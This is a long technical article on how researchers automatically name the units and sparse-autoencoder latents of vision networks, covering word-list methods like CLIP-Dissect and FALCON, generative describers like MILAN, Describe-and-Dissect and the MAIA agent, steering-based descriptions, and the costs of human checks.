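Oikarinen and Weng also tested the labels of units that the network relies on for its decisions. For each image, they found the unit in the last hidden layer that contributed most to the network's decision, then guessed the decision from that unit's label alone. They guessed right for 10.3% of images with CLIP-Dissect's labels, 3.4% with Network Dissection's and 2.3% with MILAN's. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes would be right 0.1% of the time. Even perfect labels would not score 100%, because the unit that contributes most to a class often detects something other than the class itself.

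All of these results date from 2022 and 2023, and most of the human judgements concern only the top ten images. When the researchers sampled from the top 1% or 5% of images instead, many showed things only loosely related to the label. (The fresh-image test by Dalal and colleagues confirmed CLIP-Dissect's names for just eight of 64 units.)

### How much the label depends on the words and the images

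CLIP-Dissect always returns a word from its list. To measure how close that word comes to the correct one, Oikarinen and Weng compared the two using a language model that scores similarity of meaning, where identical names score 1. For the output units of the ResNet-50, the averages were:

| Probing images | Candidate words | Similarity to the correct name |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Broden's concepts | 0.42 |
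| ImageNet | 3,000 common words | 0.42 |
| ImageNet | 10,000 common words | 0.47 |
| ImageNet | 20,000 common words | 0.53 |
| ImageNet | the 1,000 class names | 0.97 |
| Broden | 20,000 common words | 0.39 |
| CIFAR-100 | 20,000 common words | 0.37 |

The choice of words matters far more than their number. Using the 1,000 class names gives almost twice the similarity of using 20,000 common words, because the common words don't include names like "miniature schnauzer". But nobody knows in advance which 1,000 words are right for a hidden unit, so the 95% accuracy on output units is weak evidence of how often hidden units get the right name.

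Accuracy also depends on the probing images. When the class names were the word list, accuracy was 95.0% with ImageNet images, 70.5% with Broden and 46.2% with CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 classes.

CIFAR-100 has no pictures of dogs or birds, yet CLIP-Dissect found the right breed for 46 of 118 dog units and the right species for 22 of 59 bird units. It correctly named a heron unit from pictures of dolphins and dinosaurs. CLIP-Dissect can choose a word if the unit's top images fit it slightly better than they fit other words, even if none of those images shows what the word names. People checking the label against those images would reject it, so a rejection by raters doesn't always mean that a label is wrong.

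Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025), in *From Colors to Classes*, labelled units in vision transformers and a ResNet-50 using 113,305 probing images and the 20,000 common words. They kept only the units whose score was above the average for their layer, and just 1,450 of the words appeared as labels for these units. Those words included "itinerary", "adorable", "firefox" and "aaa", though such words made up a small share of the labels. In the first layer of one transformer, 19 units had the label "green".

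They used each layer's average score as the cut-off because the scores depend on the word list and the probing images. Oikarinen and Weng had suggested a fixed threshold of 0.16 for calling a unit interpretable, but that threshold may not be reliable in another set-up. However, using the average keeps a similar share of units in every layer, so it can't be used to tell whether one layer is easier to interpret than another.

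### Captions and contrasting images

Kalibhat, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Subspaces in Image Representations*, changed both the pictures given to CLIP and the source of the words. Their method, FALCON, crops each exemplar to the region that matters for the unit, then uses CLIP to find the five best-fitting captions in LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned pictures. It scores each word in these captions by how well the captions containing it fit the crops.

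It then looks for contrasting images, which activate the network's other units much as the exemplars do but barely activate this one. It removes any word that also comes up for these images. For one unit, the exemplars gave "white", "dog", "shaggy", "coat", "komondor" and "corded". The contrasting images also showed white dogs, so the method dropped the first two words and kept the other four, which describe a komondor, a breed whose coat hangs in cords.

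In a Mechanical Turk study of 115 units, people chose FALCON's words as the best description 86% of the time, compared with 13% for MILAN and 0.1% for Network Dissection. The task favoured FALCON because people had to pick words that fit the exemplars but not the contrasting images, and of the three methods only FALCON uses contrasting images.

FALCON also leaves most units unnamed. Only about 20% had more than ten images above FALCON's activation threshold, and some of those still had no visible theme. Hoang, Vu and Thai (2024), in *LLM-assisted Concept Discovery*, ran it on 100 output units of a ResNet-50 and got descriptions for 11. For the scorpion unit, the top words were "swatch", "carpet" and "iii". For the harvestman unit, though, FALCON gave the exact word, while their own method gave "spiders".

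Kalibhat and colleagues addressed this by naming groups of units. One unit responded to both fly agaric mushrooms and underwater corals, and another to rockets and morel mushrooms. The images that strongly activated both units showed only the texture of morels. Likewise, the name for the four skyscraper units fitted the group better than any one unit.

### A weighted sum over the whole range

Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, questioned whether exemplars are enough, including the 100 that CLIP-Dissect uses. They switched off each unit of a ResNet-50 and measured how much this changed the network's accuracy and loss on each of 50,000 images. The top 15 images accounted for 0.26% of a unit's total effect, the top 100 for 1.5%, and the top 10% for 31%. On average, an image in the top 100 mattered roughly seven or eight times as much as an image in the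 full set, but most of the effect came from the thousands of images that are not used as exemplars. In the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied, by contrast, neurons had most of their influence near the ends of their range, although the two groups measured influence differently.

Their alternative describes a unit by a formula such as 2 × lamp + 0.5 × candle. If SigLIP gives an image a probability of 0.9 for "lamp" and 0.2 for "candle", the formula predicts an activation of 1.9. To find the formula, the method does the following:

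1. Use SigLIP to estimate the probability that each concept is present in each image. Two extra parameters, fitted on ImageNet's labels, bring these estimates closer to human judgements.
2. Fit a weighted sum of concepts to the unit's activation on all the training images, with a penalty that pushes most weights to zero.
3. Build a short formula by adding one concept at a time. Stop at ten concepts, or when another one raises the correlation with the real activation by less than 0.02 on images held back for this purpose.

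One unit's formula starts with 2.78 × snowmobile + 2.60 × ski + 1.97 × sled. At lower activations, the same unit responds to dogs and similar animals, which labels based on its exemplars leave out. Sled dogs may be the connection, but the paper doesn't test this.

For the last hidden layer of the ResNet-50, the formulas' predictions had an average correlation of 0.38 with the real activation on new images. The correlation was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect's labels, 0.12 for Network Dissection's and 0.09 for MILAN's. The comparison favored the formulas because they contained nearly five concepts on average, while the other methods gave a single label, and because another SigLIP model made the predictions. When a CLIP model made the predictions instead, the formulas still had the higher correlation, 0.30 to 0.17.

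A correlation of 0.38 means the formula explains about 14% of the variation in activation. The result is even weaker when the predicted activation replaces the real one inside the network. On a scale where 0 is no better than always using the unit's average and 1 is perfect, the formulas scored 0.07 and the older methods about 0.02. Oikarinen and Weng think much of the problem is that many units have no simple explanation.

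### Features that words can activate

All these methods use CLIP to name the units of another network. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) trained a version of CLIP whose own features are easy to name. They changed the usual training by setting negative values in the final embedding to zero and making the embedding 72 times longer, with 55,296 entries. Fewer than 1% of these entries are active for a typical input, much as in a sparse autoencoder.

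Images and text activate the same set of features, so a feature can be named directly from the words that activate it, without comparing its activation with a second model's scores. The researchers ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and listed the ones that activated each feature most. One feature responds most strongly to the word "dog" and to dogs in photographs, logos and writing.

This had not worked well with existing CLIP models, because most latents in sparse autoencoders trained on them responded only to images or only to text. Most of Sparse CLIP's features respond to both, and its most interpretable version averaged 75.1% on six classification tests, the same as an ordinary CLIP model of similar size.

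The evidence that the words fit the images is less complete. Qin and colleagues compared top words with top images and found that the two agreed for most features, but reported no human ratings. One feature responds to pictures of British money, buildings and food, but most of its top words are names of cities, so a label taken from the words alone would be misleading.

The names also change during training. One feature went from "goatee" to "Ryan Gosling" to "David Beckham", so an index made from an early version of the model would soon be out of date. The method also can't name the units of a network that someone else has already trained, so CLIP-Dissect and similar methods are still needed for those.

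### Where CLIP is a poor annotator

CLIP-Dissect ignores where in the image a unit responds. It averages the activation map, which favours large objects over small ones, and gives CLIP the whole image. CLIP tends to name the main subject, as people do. CLIP-Dissect missed that one unit in the first layer of a ResNet-152 responds to white backgrounds.

Newer image-text models haven't solved this by themselves, and linear explanations still use one number per image. Directing the model to a specific region helps. FALCON crops the image. Sammani and Deligiannis (2024), in *Interpreting and Analysing CLIP's Zero-Shot Image Classification via Mutual Knowledge*, draw a red circle around a region or blur everything else, which keeps some of the context. They cite earlier work in which this was much better than cropping at locating things. The segmentation models that La Rosa and Gilpin (2025) used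 go further by outlining the concept itself.

Low-level concepts are difficult for a related reason. CLIP-Dissect gave the label "underwater" to a unit that probably detects blue, and "zebra" to one that probably detects stripes. Human annotators also labelled the first unit "underwater". CLIP does get many plain colours right, including green, purple and pink. In the second of the ResNet-50's five layers, linear explanations raised the correlation from 0.07 to 0.23, still well below the 0.38 they reached in the last hidden layer. However, the model that makes the predictions can't detect fine detail either, so good labels in early layers may score too low.

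Specialist images cause a different kind of error, because CLIP may recognize the type of picture better than its content. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) gives an example from skin images. Several labelling methods named one unit "trichoscopic close-up", after a technique for photographing hair and scalp at high magnification. Contrasting images taken with the same technique didn't activate the unit, so the label couldn't be right. When one method took those images into account, it labelled the unit "longitudinal nail streaks", a medical sign.

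Contrasting images don't always help. They made CLIP-Dissect switch to an unrelated label for another unit, whose exemplars all contained hair. Kalibhat and colleagues suggest replacing CLIP with a version trained on medical images and taking the words from radiology reports. That should work better, but only in fields that have their own version of CLIP.

A fixed list limits what a label can express. Longer lists helped CLIP-Dissect, but linear explanations did better with 8,438 words chosen to suit the images (0.38) than with the 20,000 common words (0.36). FALCON's captions supply a much wider vocabulary, but as Hoang and colleagues point out, it can't produce a phrase that isn't in them. Combining words is possible but takes a lot of computation, since 20,000 words make about 200 million pairs. When Oikarinen and Weng tried it with CLIP-Dissect, they combined only the 100 best single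 words for each unit. Generative models can produce labels without a fixed list.

CLIP is also weak on relations and negation. It often gives nearly the same score to "a dog chasing a cat" and "a cat chasing a dog", and it can score "a room without a lamp" highly for a picture of a room with one. This is unsurprising, because the wrong captions in a training batch usually describe completely different pictures, so recognising the things mentioned is usually enough to find the right one.

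This does little harm while every label is a single noun. It matters for units like the one that responds to grass only near animals, because CLIP may not distinguish "grass near animals" from "animals near grass" or "grass without animals". It is safer to score "grass" and "animals" separately and combine the results outside the model, as Mu and Andreas did with AND and NOT. SigLIP and Sparse CLIP probably have the same problem, since they also learn by matching whole images to whole captions. Sparse CLIP may even be worse with scenes that contain several things. It found the right photograph for a caption 41.8% of the time, against 45.5% for the ordinary model, and its developers suspect that it concentrates on the main subject.

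Finally, a label can change when the probing images change very slightly. In *Corrupting Neuron Explanations of Deep Visual Features*, Srivastava, Oikarinen and Weng (2023) added hard-to-see random noise to the images, with a standard deviation of 0.02 on pixel values from 0 to 1. This changed the labels of up to 28% of units in the deeper layers. With noise designed to change labels, they changed more than 80% of them by altering fewer than 10% of the images, and changed one unit's label from "buses" to "beds".

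They tested Network Dissection and MILAN, not CLIP-Dissect, but CLIP-Dissect doesn't appear to be any more stable. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) compared it with Network Dissection on 100 random resamples of the probing set and found Network Dissection's labels more stable, possibly because it uses the location of the activation. Oikarinen and Weng hope that linear explanations are harder to disturb, since they depend on all the images and not just the top 100, but they didn't test this. For now, the practical remedy is to repeat the labelling on several resamples and distrust any name that keeps changing.

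## Letting a generative model write the description

A generative model can write a phrase such as "grass near animals", which a word list is unlikely to contain. Its descriptions can therefore be more exact, but they can also include details unrelated to the unit.

### A captioner trained on human descriptions

Hernandez and colleagues used their 60,000 human descriptions of units to train MILAN, an early system of this kind. MILAN's captioning model takes all 15 of a unit's exemplars together, whereas ordinary captioning models describe one photograph at a time. A mask on each exemplar marks where the unit is active. An image classifier first converts the exemplars into features from five of its layers, which carry information about colours and edges as well as objects. The captioning model then writes a phrase one word at a time.

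This model estimates $p(d \mid E)$, the probability that a person would write description $d$ for the exemplars $E$. The obvious choice is the most probable description, but people often write things that are true and too general. Annotators described one AlexNet unit as "text", for example, when it responds specifically to text on screens. Hernandez and colleagues therefore trained a second model on the descriptions alone, without the pictures. It estimates $p(d)$, the probability that a person would write $d$ for any unit at all. MILAN looks for the description with the highest *pointwise mutual information*, which compares the two probabilities:

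$$\mathrm{pmi}(d; E) = \log p(d \mid E) - \log p(d)$$

A phrase scores well if the exemplars make it much more likely than usual. Applying the full penalty for phrases that are likely anyway produced clumsy wording, because it also discouraged common words such as "the". The researchers therefore multiplied the penalty by a weight $\lambda$ of 0.2 and applied the formula only to phrases to which the captioning model already gave a high probability.

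With invented probabilities, the calculation for the "text" unit might look like this:

| Description | $p(d \mid E)$ | $p(d)$ | $\log p(d \mid E)$ | Score with $\lambda = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "text" | 0.10 | 0.02 | −2.30 | −1.52 |
| "text on screens" | 0.04 | 0.0001 | −3.22 | −1.38 |

"Text" has the highest plain likelihood, while "text on screens" has the highest weighted score. The correction is fairly mild, because the longer phrase, though 200 times rarer in general, scores higher only if its probability given the exemplars is at least 35% of the shorter one's.

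### What a BERTScore of 0.35 means

To test MILAN, Hernandez and colleagues trained it on all but one of their networks, then compared its descriptions of the remaining network's units with the annotators'. The table shows the average BERTScores and how closely the annotators agreed with each other.

| Network left out | Network Dissection | Most likely caption | MILAN | Annotators with each other |
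|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, objects | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.38 | 0.25 |
| AlexNet, scenes | 0.21 | 0.31 | 0.37 | 0.27 |
| ResNet152, objects | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.21 |
| ResNet152, scenes | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.31 | 0.17 |

A score of 0.35 doesn't mean that 35% of the descriptions are right, since BERTScore only compares wording.

MILAN agreed with the human annotators more than they agreed with each other, but this doesn't mean that it describes units better than people do. A model trained on many people's descriptions learns the typical answer, which is usually closer to each person's answer than those answers are to one another. If three people estimate a length as 3, 6 and 9 metres, their estimates differ from each other by an average of 4 metres, but an estimate of 6 metres differs from theirs by an average of 2. MILAN's phrases are typical in this sense. They average 2.7 words, compared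 with 4.5 for the human ones, and use about 1,000 different words, compared with about 4,600.

In *Interpreting Neurons in Deep Vision Networks with Language Models*, Bai, Iyer and colleagues (2024) gave the same label, "depictions", to 103 units of a ResNet-152 for which at least two of the three human descriptions were similar. On all three similarity measures they tried, this useless label matched the human descriptions better on average than MILAN, CLIP-Dissect or their own method did. A BERTScore of 0.35 is therefore weak evidence that a description is correct, and small differences between methods mean very little.

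The drop on unfamiliar networks is easier to interpret because both scores are MILAN's. When Hernandez and colleagues trained it on 90% of an image generator's units, it scored 0.49 or 0.52 on the other 10%, depending on the generator. When they trained it only on classifiers, it scored 0.34 on the generators. The drop was smaller for some classifiers. On unfamiliar concepts, MILAN labelled brass instruments "noodle dishes", used vague phrases like "similar color patterns", or described the surroundings instead of the highlighted region. It also failed to mention cupcakes when describing a unit that responds to dog faces and cupcakes.

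Rough descriptions can still be useful for searching a network. Hernandez and colleagues trained a classifier on photographs, half of which had the correct class name written in a corner, and tested it on photographs with random class names. Its accuracy was 58.8%, compared with 69.9% when there was no writing. MILAN's descriptions mentioned text, words or letters for 300 of the 1,024 units examined. Removing 13 of these units raised accuracy by 4.9 points. The gain was 3.1 points when the researchers decided how many units to remove without using the misleading photographs. For this purpose, the descriptions only needed to show that a unit was related to writing.

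### Captions, a summary and generated test images

MILAN needs training data from people, and its quality depends on how similar a new network is to the old ones. Bai and colleagues avoided both problems by combining general-purpose models. Their method, *Describe-and-Dissect*, works as follows:

1. Crop the most activating images to the regions where the unit responds, and add the crops to the probing set alongside the whole images.
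2. Caption each of the unit's top images with BLIP, a model that describes single pictures.
3. Give the captions to GPT-3.5 Turbo and ask for phrases of one to five words that cover what most of them have in common. This produces five candidates.
4. Use an image generator to make ten pictures of each candidate, run all 50 through the network and rank them by how strongly they activate the unit.
5. Choose the candidate whose pictures rank highest, taking into account how much they resemble the original exemplars.

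Step 5 averages the squared ranks of each candidate's five best-ranked pictures. Suppose the pictures for "bedside lamps" have ranks 1, 2, 4, 5 and 8, and those for "warm light" have ranks 3, 6, 7, 9 and 10. The averages are 22 and 55, so "bedside lamps" comes first. The candidate with the lowest average gets 4 points, the next gets 3, and so on down to 0 for the fifth. The method then multiplies each candidate's points by the average CLIP similarity between its pictures and the exemplars. If the similarities are 0.7 for "bedside lamps" and 0.8 for "warm light", the final scores are 2.8 and 2.4.

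Generated images can help show whether a unit detects lamps or their glow, which exemplars alone can't do. But this only works if the generator draws warm light without a lamp, and it may well add one.

Bai and colleagues asked Mechanical Turk workers to rate descriptions of 1,000 units, with three workers per unit. Each worker saw a unit's top ten images, rated four descriptions from 1 to 5, and then picked the best one. The researchers threw out about a quarter of the responses because the description the worker picked wasn't among those they had rated highest.

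| Method | Mean rating, ResNet-50 | Chosen as best | Mean rating, ResNet-18 | Chosen as best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Describe-and-Dissect | 4.15 | 51% | 4.14 | 55% |
| CLIP-Dissect | 3.67 | 23% | 3.52 | 19% |
| MILAN | 3.21 | 13% | 3.14 | 13% |
| Network Dissection | 3.14 | 13% | 3.33 | 13% |

Describe-and-Dissect won clearly, but the workers only judged whether a phrase fits ten exemplars. Broad phrases do well on that test, and the method produces many, such as "blue-themed scenes" and "animal and human portraits". The study may also have put MILAN at a disadvantage by showing the images with the highest mean activation. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that those with the highest maximum activation would probably have suited MILAN better.

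The generated pictures contributed little. In a separate test on 200 units, the average rating was 3.84 for the first candidate from step 3 and 3.97 for the one chosen in step 5. Most of the method's advantage seems to come from the captions and the summary.

For output units, the descriptions had an average similarity of 0.46 to the class names, well above MILAN's 0.28. But CLIP-Dissect reached 0.53 on what appears to be the same measure by choosing from 20,000 common words, even though many of the class names weren't among them. The probing images differed somewhat, but the result suggests that writing a description freely doesn't guarantee a more exact name than choosing from a long list.

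The method is also much slower, at about 39 seconds per unit. It would take about 42 hours to describe the roughly 3,900 units that CLIP-Dissect named in four minutes.

### An agent that runs its own experiments

Describe-and-Dissect tests its candidates only once. *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024) introduced MAIA, an agent that can revise its candidates after testing them. MAIA used GPT-4V, a vision-language model, to write and run short programs. It could find a unit's 15 exemplars, generate new images, edit existing ones and measure the unit's activation on each.

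MAIA usually started with the exemplars, proposed an explanation and designed images to test it. In an example from MIT CSAIL's *MIT researchers advance automated interpretability in AI models*, it added a bow tie to a picture of a face, and the unit's activation rose. Since the edit was meant to change nothing else, this is much better evidence that the unit responds to bow ties than a set of exemplars that all contain them. MAIA could also check whether a bow tie on a pet had the same effect as one on a child.

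Real hidden units have no known correct description, so the researchers built 85 artificial ones from a model that finds and outlines any named concept. Some responded to a single concept, such as stripes. Others responded to either of two concepts, or to one concept only when another was present, such as a dog with a leash. Mechanical Turk workers then saw the correct description and chose which of two proposed descriptions matched it better:

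- They preferred MAIA to MILAN 73% of the time.
- They preferred human experts to MILAN 83% of the time.
- They preferred MAIA to human experts 53% of the time.

The experts used the same tools as MAIA, so the last result suggests that MAIA was about as good as they were at this task. However, the experts beat MILAN by a wider margin than MAIA did, perhaps because they described only a quarter of the units. The artificial units were probably easier to describe than real ones, because they were limited to simple concepts that the outlining model could detect.

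For 300 real units, the researchers automated the evaluation. GPT-4 turned the descriptions into prompts for an image generator, and the researchers measured how strongly the matching images activated each unit. MAIA's descriptions did better than MILAN's on all three networks and were often about as good as the experts'.

Rott Shaham and colleagues report that MAIA sometimes drew conclusions from too few images or looked only for evidence that supported its first hypothesis. For example, to test whether a unit detects bow ties, it might generate ten pictures of bow ties, get high activations and stop, without trying neckties or collars. As a partial remedy, MAIA could ask a fresh copy of GPT-4V, with no record of the earlier experiments, to describe the images. The image tools also failed at times. Asking the image editor to replace a bow tie with a plain shirt worked better than asking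 it to remove the bow tie.

Newer models have made such agents more capable. *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent* (2025) describes SAIA, which builds on MAIA's tools but can also reuse results from earlier experiments in later code and run on more recent models, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet. It isn't clear how much the experiments improve the descriptions. The LessWrong post *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that, in a test on language-model latents, an agent with tools only matched the automatic scores of a method that writes its explanation in one pass.

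Having to run experiments on every unit is another obstacle. In *AnyBottle*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) avoid this by selecting the latents that a classifier needs for a particular task and using MAIA to name only those, often a few dozen instead of thousands. They recommend that a person check the names, which is feasible for such a short list, and say that verifying MAIA's naming "remains open".

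### One prompt per latent

Many studies of sparse autoencoders use a simpler approach, showing a vision-language model the images that most activate a latent and using the model's answer as the label. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026) did this with GPT-5.5 in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They wanted to detect images unlike those a classifier was trained on and explain how they differed.

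They trained autoencoders on several layers of two classifiers and collected the top 25 training images for each latent, though their prompt and a figure caption describe a grid of nine. GPT-5.5 received the images with their activation strengths and completed the sentence "the main thing this neuron does is find". The prompt included a few example answers, such as "white and brown dogs" and "spiders on a spider web". The images were shown whole, without highlighting, so GPT-5.5 had no direct information about which part of an image the latent responded to.

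Karmacharya and colleagues report no human check of the labels. They asked GPT-5.5 to judge whether the labels of the most active latents fitted new images, and told it to reject a label only if it clearly didn't apply. GPT-5.5 judged that labels fitted ordinary images more often than unusual ones. The comparison is useful because the same lenient rule applied to both groups, but it gives little evidence of how many labels are right. GPT-5.5 also wrote the labels, so it may repeat its mistakes when judging them. The detection method doesn't use the labels, so errors in them affect only the explanations.

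For one of the classifiers, the autoencoders had up to 8,192 latents in total. Three raters spending half a minute on each label would have needed about 205 hours combined to check them all, but only five to check a random sample of 200.

Other recent studies do some checking, but not always of the labels themselves. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* (2026) describes a pipeline in which a model writes a label from up to five examples, then classifies new examples by whether they match it. In early results, adding heatmaps of the model's attention typically raised the F1 score by about 0.2. Because the non-matching examples were random, a label like "birds" could score well for a latent that responds only to feathers.

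Ding, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers*, had GPT-5-nano list what was visible in thousands of icons, then named each feature after the concepts that correlated best with its activation. This is close to matching units with labelled images, except that a model did the labelling. Human annotators who checked the labels rated the abstract ones 3.86 out of 5 for relevance on average, compared with 1.85 for random pairs, and found that an average of only 0.68 of the ten concrete words per icon were missing from the picture. These checks don't show that the features have the right names, since a feature can correlate with "fire" because it responds to orange.

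Klotz and colleagues write that, as of June 2026, researchers still evaluated vision autoencoders mostly with selected examples and structural measures, such as how well an autoencoder reconstructs activations. Neither measures how often a label is correct.

### Activating a latent and asking what the model sees

All the methods so far start from images that activate a unit. Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering*, activate the latent directly. Their method works on vision-language models, in which an image encoder passes its output to a language model. In the autoencoder formula $\hat{x} = W_2 f + b_2$, each latent has its own column of $W_2$, a direction $w_i$ that it adds to the reconstruction. To describe latent $i$, they do the following:

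1. Give the encoder a blank white image.
2. At the layer where they trained the autoencoder, add $\alpha w_i$ to the activations at every position. The number $\alpha$ sets the strength.
3. Let the rest of the model run as usual, and ask it what it sees.

If the latent represents branches, the model's description should mention branches even though the image is blank. This method, called steering, shows how a latent affects the model's output, whereas exemplars show which inputs activate the latent. Steering therefore comes closer to showing how the network uses the latent. It also needs no probing set. But a white image with one latent forced on everywhere is very unusual for the network, so the result may differ from the latent's normal effect. Steering also requires a language model that can take the encoder's output as input, so it can't be applied directly to an ordinary image classifier.

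Ferrando and colleagues compared steering with descriptions based on the top five images, and with a hybrid that shows the model those images while also adding the latent's direction. One of their tests generated new images from each description and used AUC to measure how well the latent's activation separated them from random photographs. These are the results when the exemplars had heatmaps:

| Source of the description | Gemma 3 | InternVL3 |
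|---|---|---|
| Steering alone | 0.675 | 0.655 |
| Top five images | 0.791 | 0.775 |
| Top five images with steering | 0.838 | 0.833 |

Steering alone did clearly worse than exemplars on this test, but about as well at predicting where in an image a latent is active. Its average IoU for Gemma 3 was 0.211, compared with 0.198 for exemplars with heatmaps and 0.211 for exemplars with the inactive regions masked out. The hybrid had the best or joint-best average on nearly every measure. Steering also improved as the language model grew from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters, and adding random directions instead of real latents gave much worse descriptions. The evaluation was almost entirely automatic, and no people rated the descriptions.

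Steering seems most useful when a description names the main subject of a picture rather than what the latent detects. For one latent, the description based on exemplars was "Bird perched on a branch amidst blossoms", while steering gave a dense cluster of thin branches and the hybrid gave "Flowering tree branch".

To see how common this was, the researchers took the 300 latents for which the two methods' IoU scores differed most. In InternVL3, exemplars with heatmaps produced an animal label for 125 latents that steering labelled as background. The number fell to 19 with masks, while the hybrid with heatmaps reduced it only to 117. These counts can't show how often the mistake occurs overall, because the researchers chose latents with large differences, but they suggest that hiding the rest of the picture works much better than drawing a heatmap over it.

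When steering and exemplars led to similar descriptions, the exemplar-based ones tended to score better. A researcher could therefore have a person first check the labels on which the two methods disagree.

### Extra details, forced guesses and unstable labels

Generated phrases often contain more detail than the evidence supports. Of the three descriptions of the branches, only steering's mentioned "small, dark berries". Describe-and-Dissect added "resting" to the label of a unit that probably responds to animal ears. Because each detail sounds plausible, a reader can easily mistake it for an observed property of the unit.

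Even researchers can find it hard to tell a useful detail from a wrong one. Bai and colleagues presented "aquatic" as an improvement on "blue" for a unit in an early layer, because the whole images showed water. Oikarinen and Weng treated the similar label "underwater" as a mistake for a unit that probably detects blue. An agent like MAIA could test directly whether such a unit detects water or blue by changing the colour of the water in the images.

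When the images have no common theme, people can leave an answer blank or write that they see nothing in common, but researchers often instruct models not to. *Through the LENS* (2026) prompts its labelling model to summarise whatever pattern it can infer, even if the examples look like noise. *Multimodal Model Diffing for Feature Discovery and Control* asks for specific answers with "no hedging". Describe-and-Dissect gave one unit with no clear theme the label "patterned items".

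In a satellite image classifier that Bai and colleagues examined, Describe-and-Dissect labeled 42% of the units in one layer "fishing". Removing all of them did not change the accuracy for any class, and Bai and colleagues concluded that the units were irrelevant to the task. It's possible that these units never activate. Every image would then tie at zero, and the "top" images might be the first ones in the dataset. ImageNet's first class is the tench, a fish that people often photograph in an angler's hands, which could explain the label. Checking that a unit activates before asking for a description would rule out this problem. The precautions suggested for human annotators, such as a "no common theme" option and sets of random images, would help with forced guesses more generally.

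The best available estimate of the overall error rate comes from a language model. *automating interpretability with agents 2* reports that 38% of 50 machine-written explanations of the model's latents failed a manual check. Some of the failures were too broad or too narrow, some were factually wrong, and some described the input when the latent was about predicting the output. The rate for vision latents could be quite different.

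Finally, the same method can give different labels on different runs, because the text, the generated images and an agent's choice of experiments all involve chance. Bai and colleagues used labels to decide which units to remove from a network, and the share removed from one layer was 59% in one experiment and 51% in another. They attribute such differences to variation in the generated labels. When *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) reran MAIA with GPT-4o, about 10 units in one network and 20 in another got no description on the first attempt. Generating each description a few times shows which labels are unstable, but it won't catch a mistake the model makes on every run, such as naming the bird instead of the branch.

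## What human checking costs and how to correct for errors

To find out whether "lamps" is a good label, people have to look at images from the channel's whole activation range, including images of lamps that don't activate it. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues ran the first crowd study that did this, in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations* (2025). The revised version, published in 2026 as *Beyond Top Activations*, is the most useful guide so far for planning a human check. They score a label by the correlation between the unit's activation and the presence of the named concept, one of the few scores that passed both tests in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*.

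Each rater on Mechanical Turk sees a label and 15 images, and ticks the images that show the concept. The rater earns 5 cents for all 15 images and Mechanical Turk charges another cent, so rating one image costs $0.004. The task takes about 15 seconds, so the rater earns about $12 an hour.

A rating is cheap, but a probing set has a lot of images. These are the costs of checking 1,000 labels on 50,000 images in three ways:

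| Design | Cost per label | Cost for 1,000 labels |
|---|---|---|
| Three raters judge every image | $600 | $600,000 |
| Raters judge a random sample, with majority voting | about $90 | about $90,000 |
| Three raters judge 180 selected images, with statistical pooling | $2.16 | $2,160 |

The second and third designs are about equally accurate, so the fair comparison is between their costs, $90,000 and $2,160, a saving of about 40-fold. Better image selection cuts the number of images needed about 13-fold, and better pooling cuts the number of ratings per image about threefold. Oikarinen and colleagues earlier estimated a saving of about 60-fold, from $45,000 to $800, so the factor depends a good deal on how one tests it.

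### Choosing which images to show

A small random sample contains too few examples of most concepts. If 1,000 of the 50,000 images show lamps, a random sample of 180 will include three or four of them on average. If only 50 images show a concept, there's an 84% chance that the sample will contain none of them, which makes it impossible to calculate a correlation.

The solution is *importance sampling*, which means drawing the informative images more often and giving each of them less weight. The correlation is the average, over all $N$ images, of a product $h_i$: the unit's activation on image $i$ times the presence of the concept, both rescaled to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If the researcher draws $n$ images, and image $i$ has probability $q_i$ of being the one drawn each time, the estimate is

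$$\hat r = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i \in \text{sample}} \frac{1/N}{q_i}\, h_i$$

Each image's weight is its chance of being drawn in a random sample divided by its actual chance of being drawn. An image that is 20 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample counts for a twentieth as much, so the oversampling cancels out on average.

The estimate varies least when $q_i$ is proportional to the size of $h_i$. It's easy to see why if all the $h_i$ are positive. Each image then contributes $h_i/q_i$ times a constant, which is the same number for every image, so any sample gives exactly the right answer. But this ideal is out of reach, because $h_i$ depends on whether the image shows the concept, which is what the raters are supposed to find out. The study uses SigLIP's guess instead:

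1. Use SigLIP to estimate the probability that each image shows the concept. Encoding the 50,000 images takes about 20 minutes on one graphics card, and only has to happen once.
2. Rescale these estimates, multiply them by the unit's rescaled activation, and turn the sizes of the products into drawing probabilities.
3. Mix these with purely random drawing, in proportions of 80% to 20%.
4. Draw 180 images, show them to the raters, and weight the answers.

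Step 3 protects against SigLIP's mistakes by giving every image at least a fifth of the chance it would have in a random sample, so no image's weight can exceed 5.

Suppose that half of the SigLIP-guided draws land on the 1,000 lamp images, spread evenly. Each lamp image is then about 20 times as likely to be drawn as in a random sample, so the raters see about 73 lamp images among the 180 instead of three or four. With a weight of about 1/20 each, these count as 3.6 images, or 2% of the 180, which is the true share of lamps.

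The benefit depends heavily on whether SigLIP can recognise the concept. *Beyond Top Activations* reports a test with 180 images per unit and no rating errors. It groups 2,048 units by how well SigLIP detects the concept, measured by AUC. The estimation errors are relative to the true correlation.

| SigLIP's AUC for the concept | Units | Error with random images | Error with selected images |
|---|---|---|---|
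| Below 0.6 | 217 | 27% | 27% |
| 0.6–0.8 | 209 | 41% | 35% |
| 0.8–0.95 | 204 | 45% | 30% |
| 0.95–0.99 | 359 | 51% | 21% |
| Above 0.99 | 1,059 | 68% | 9% |

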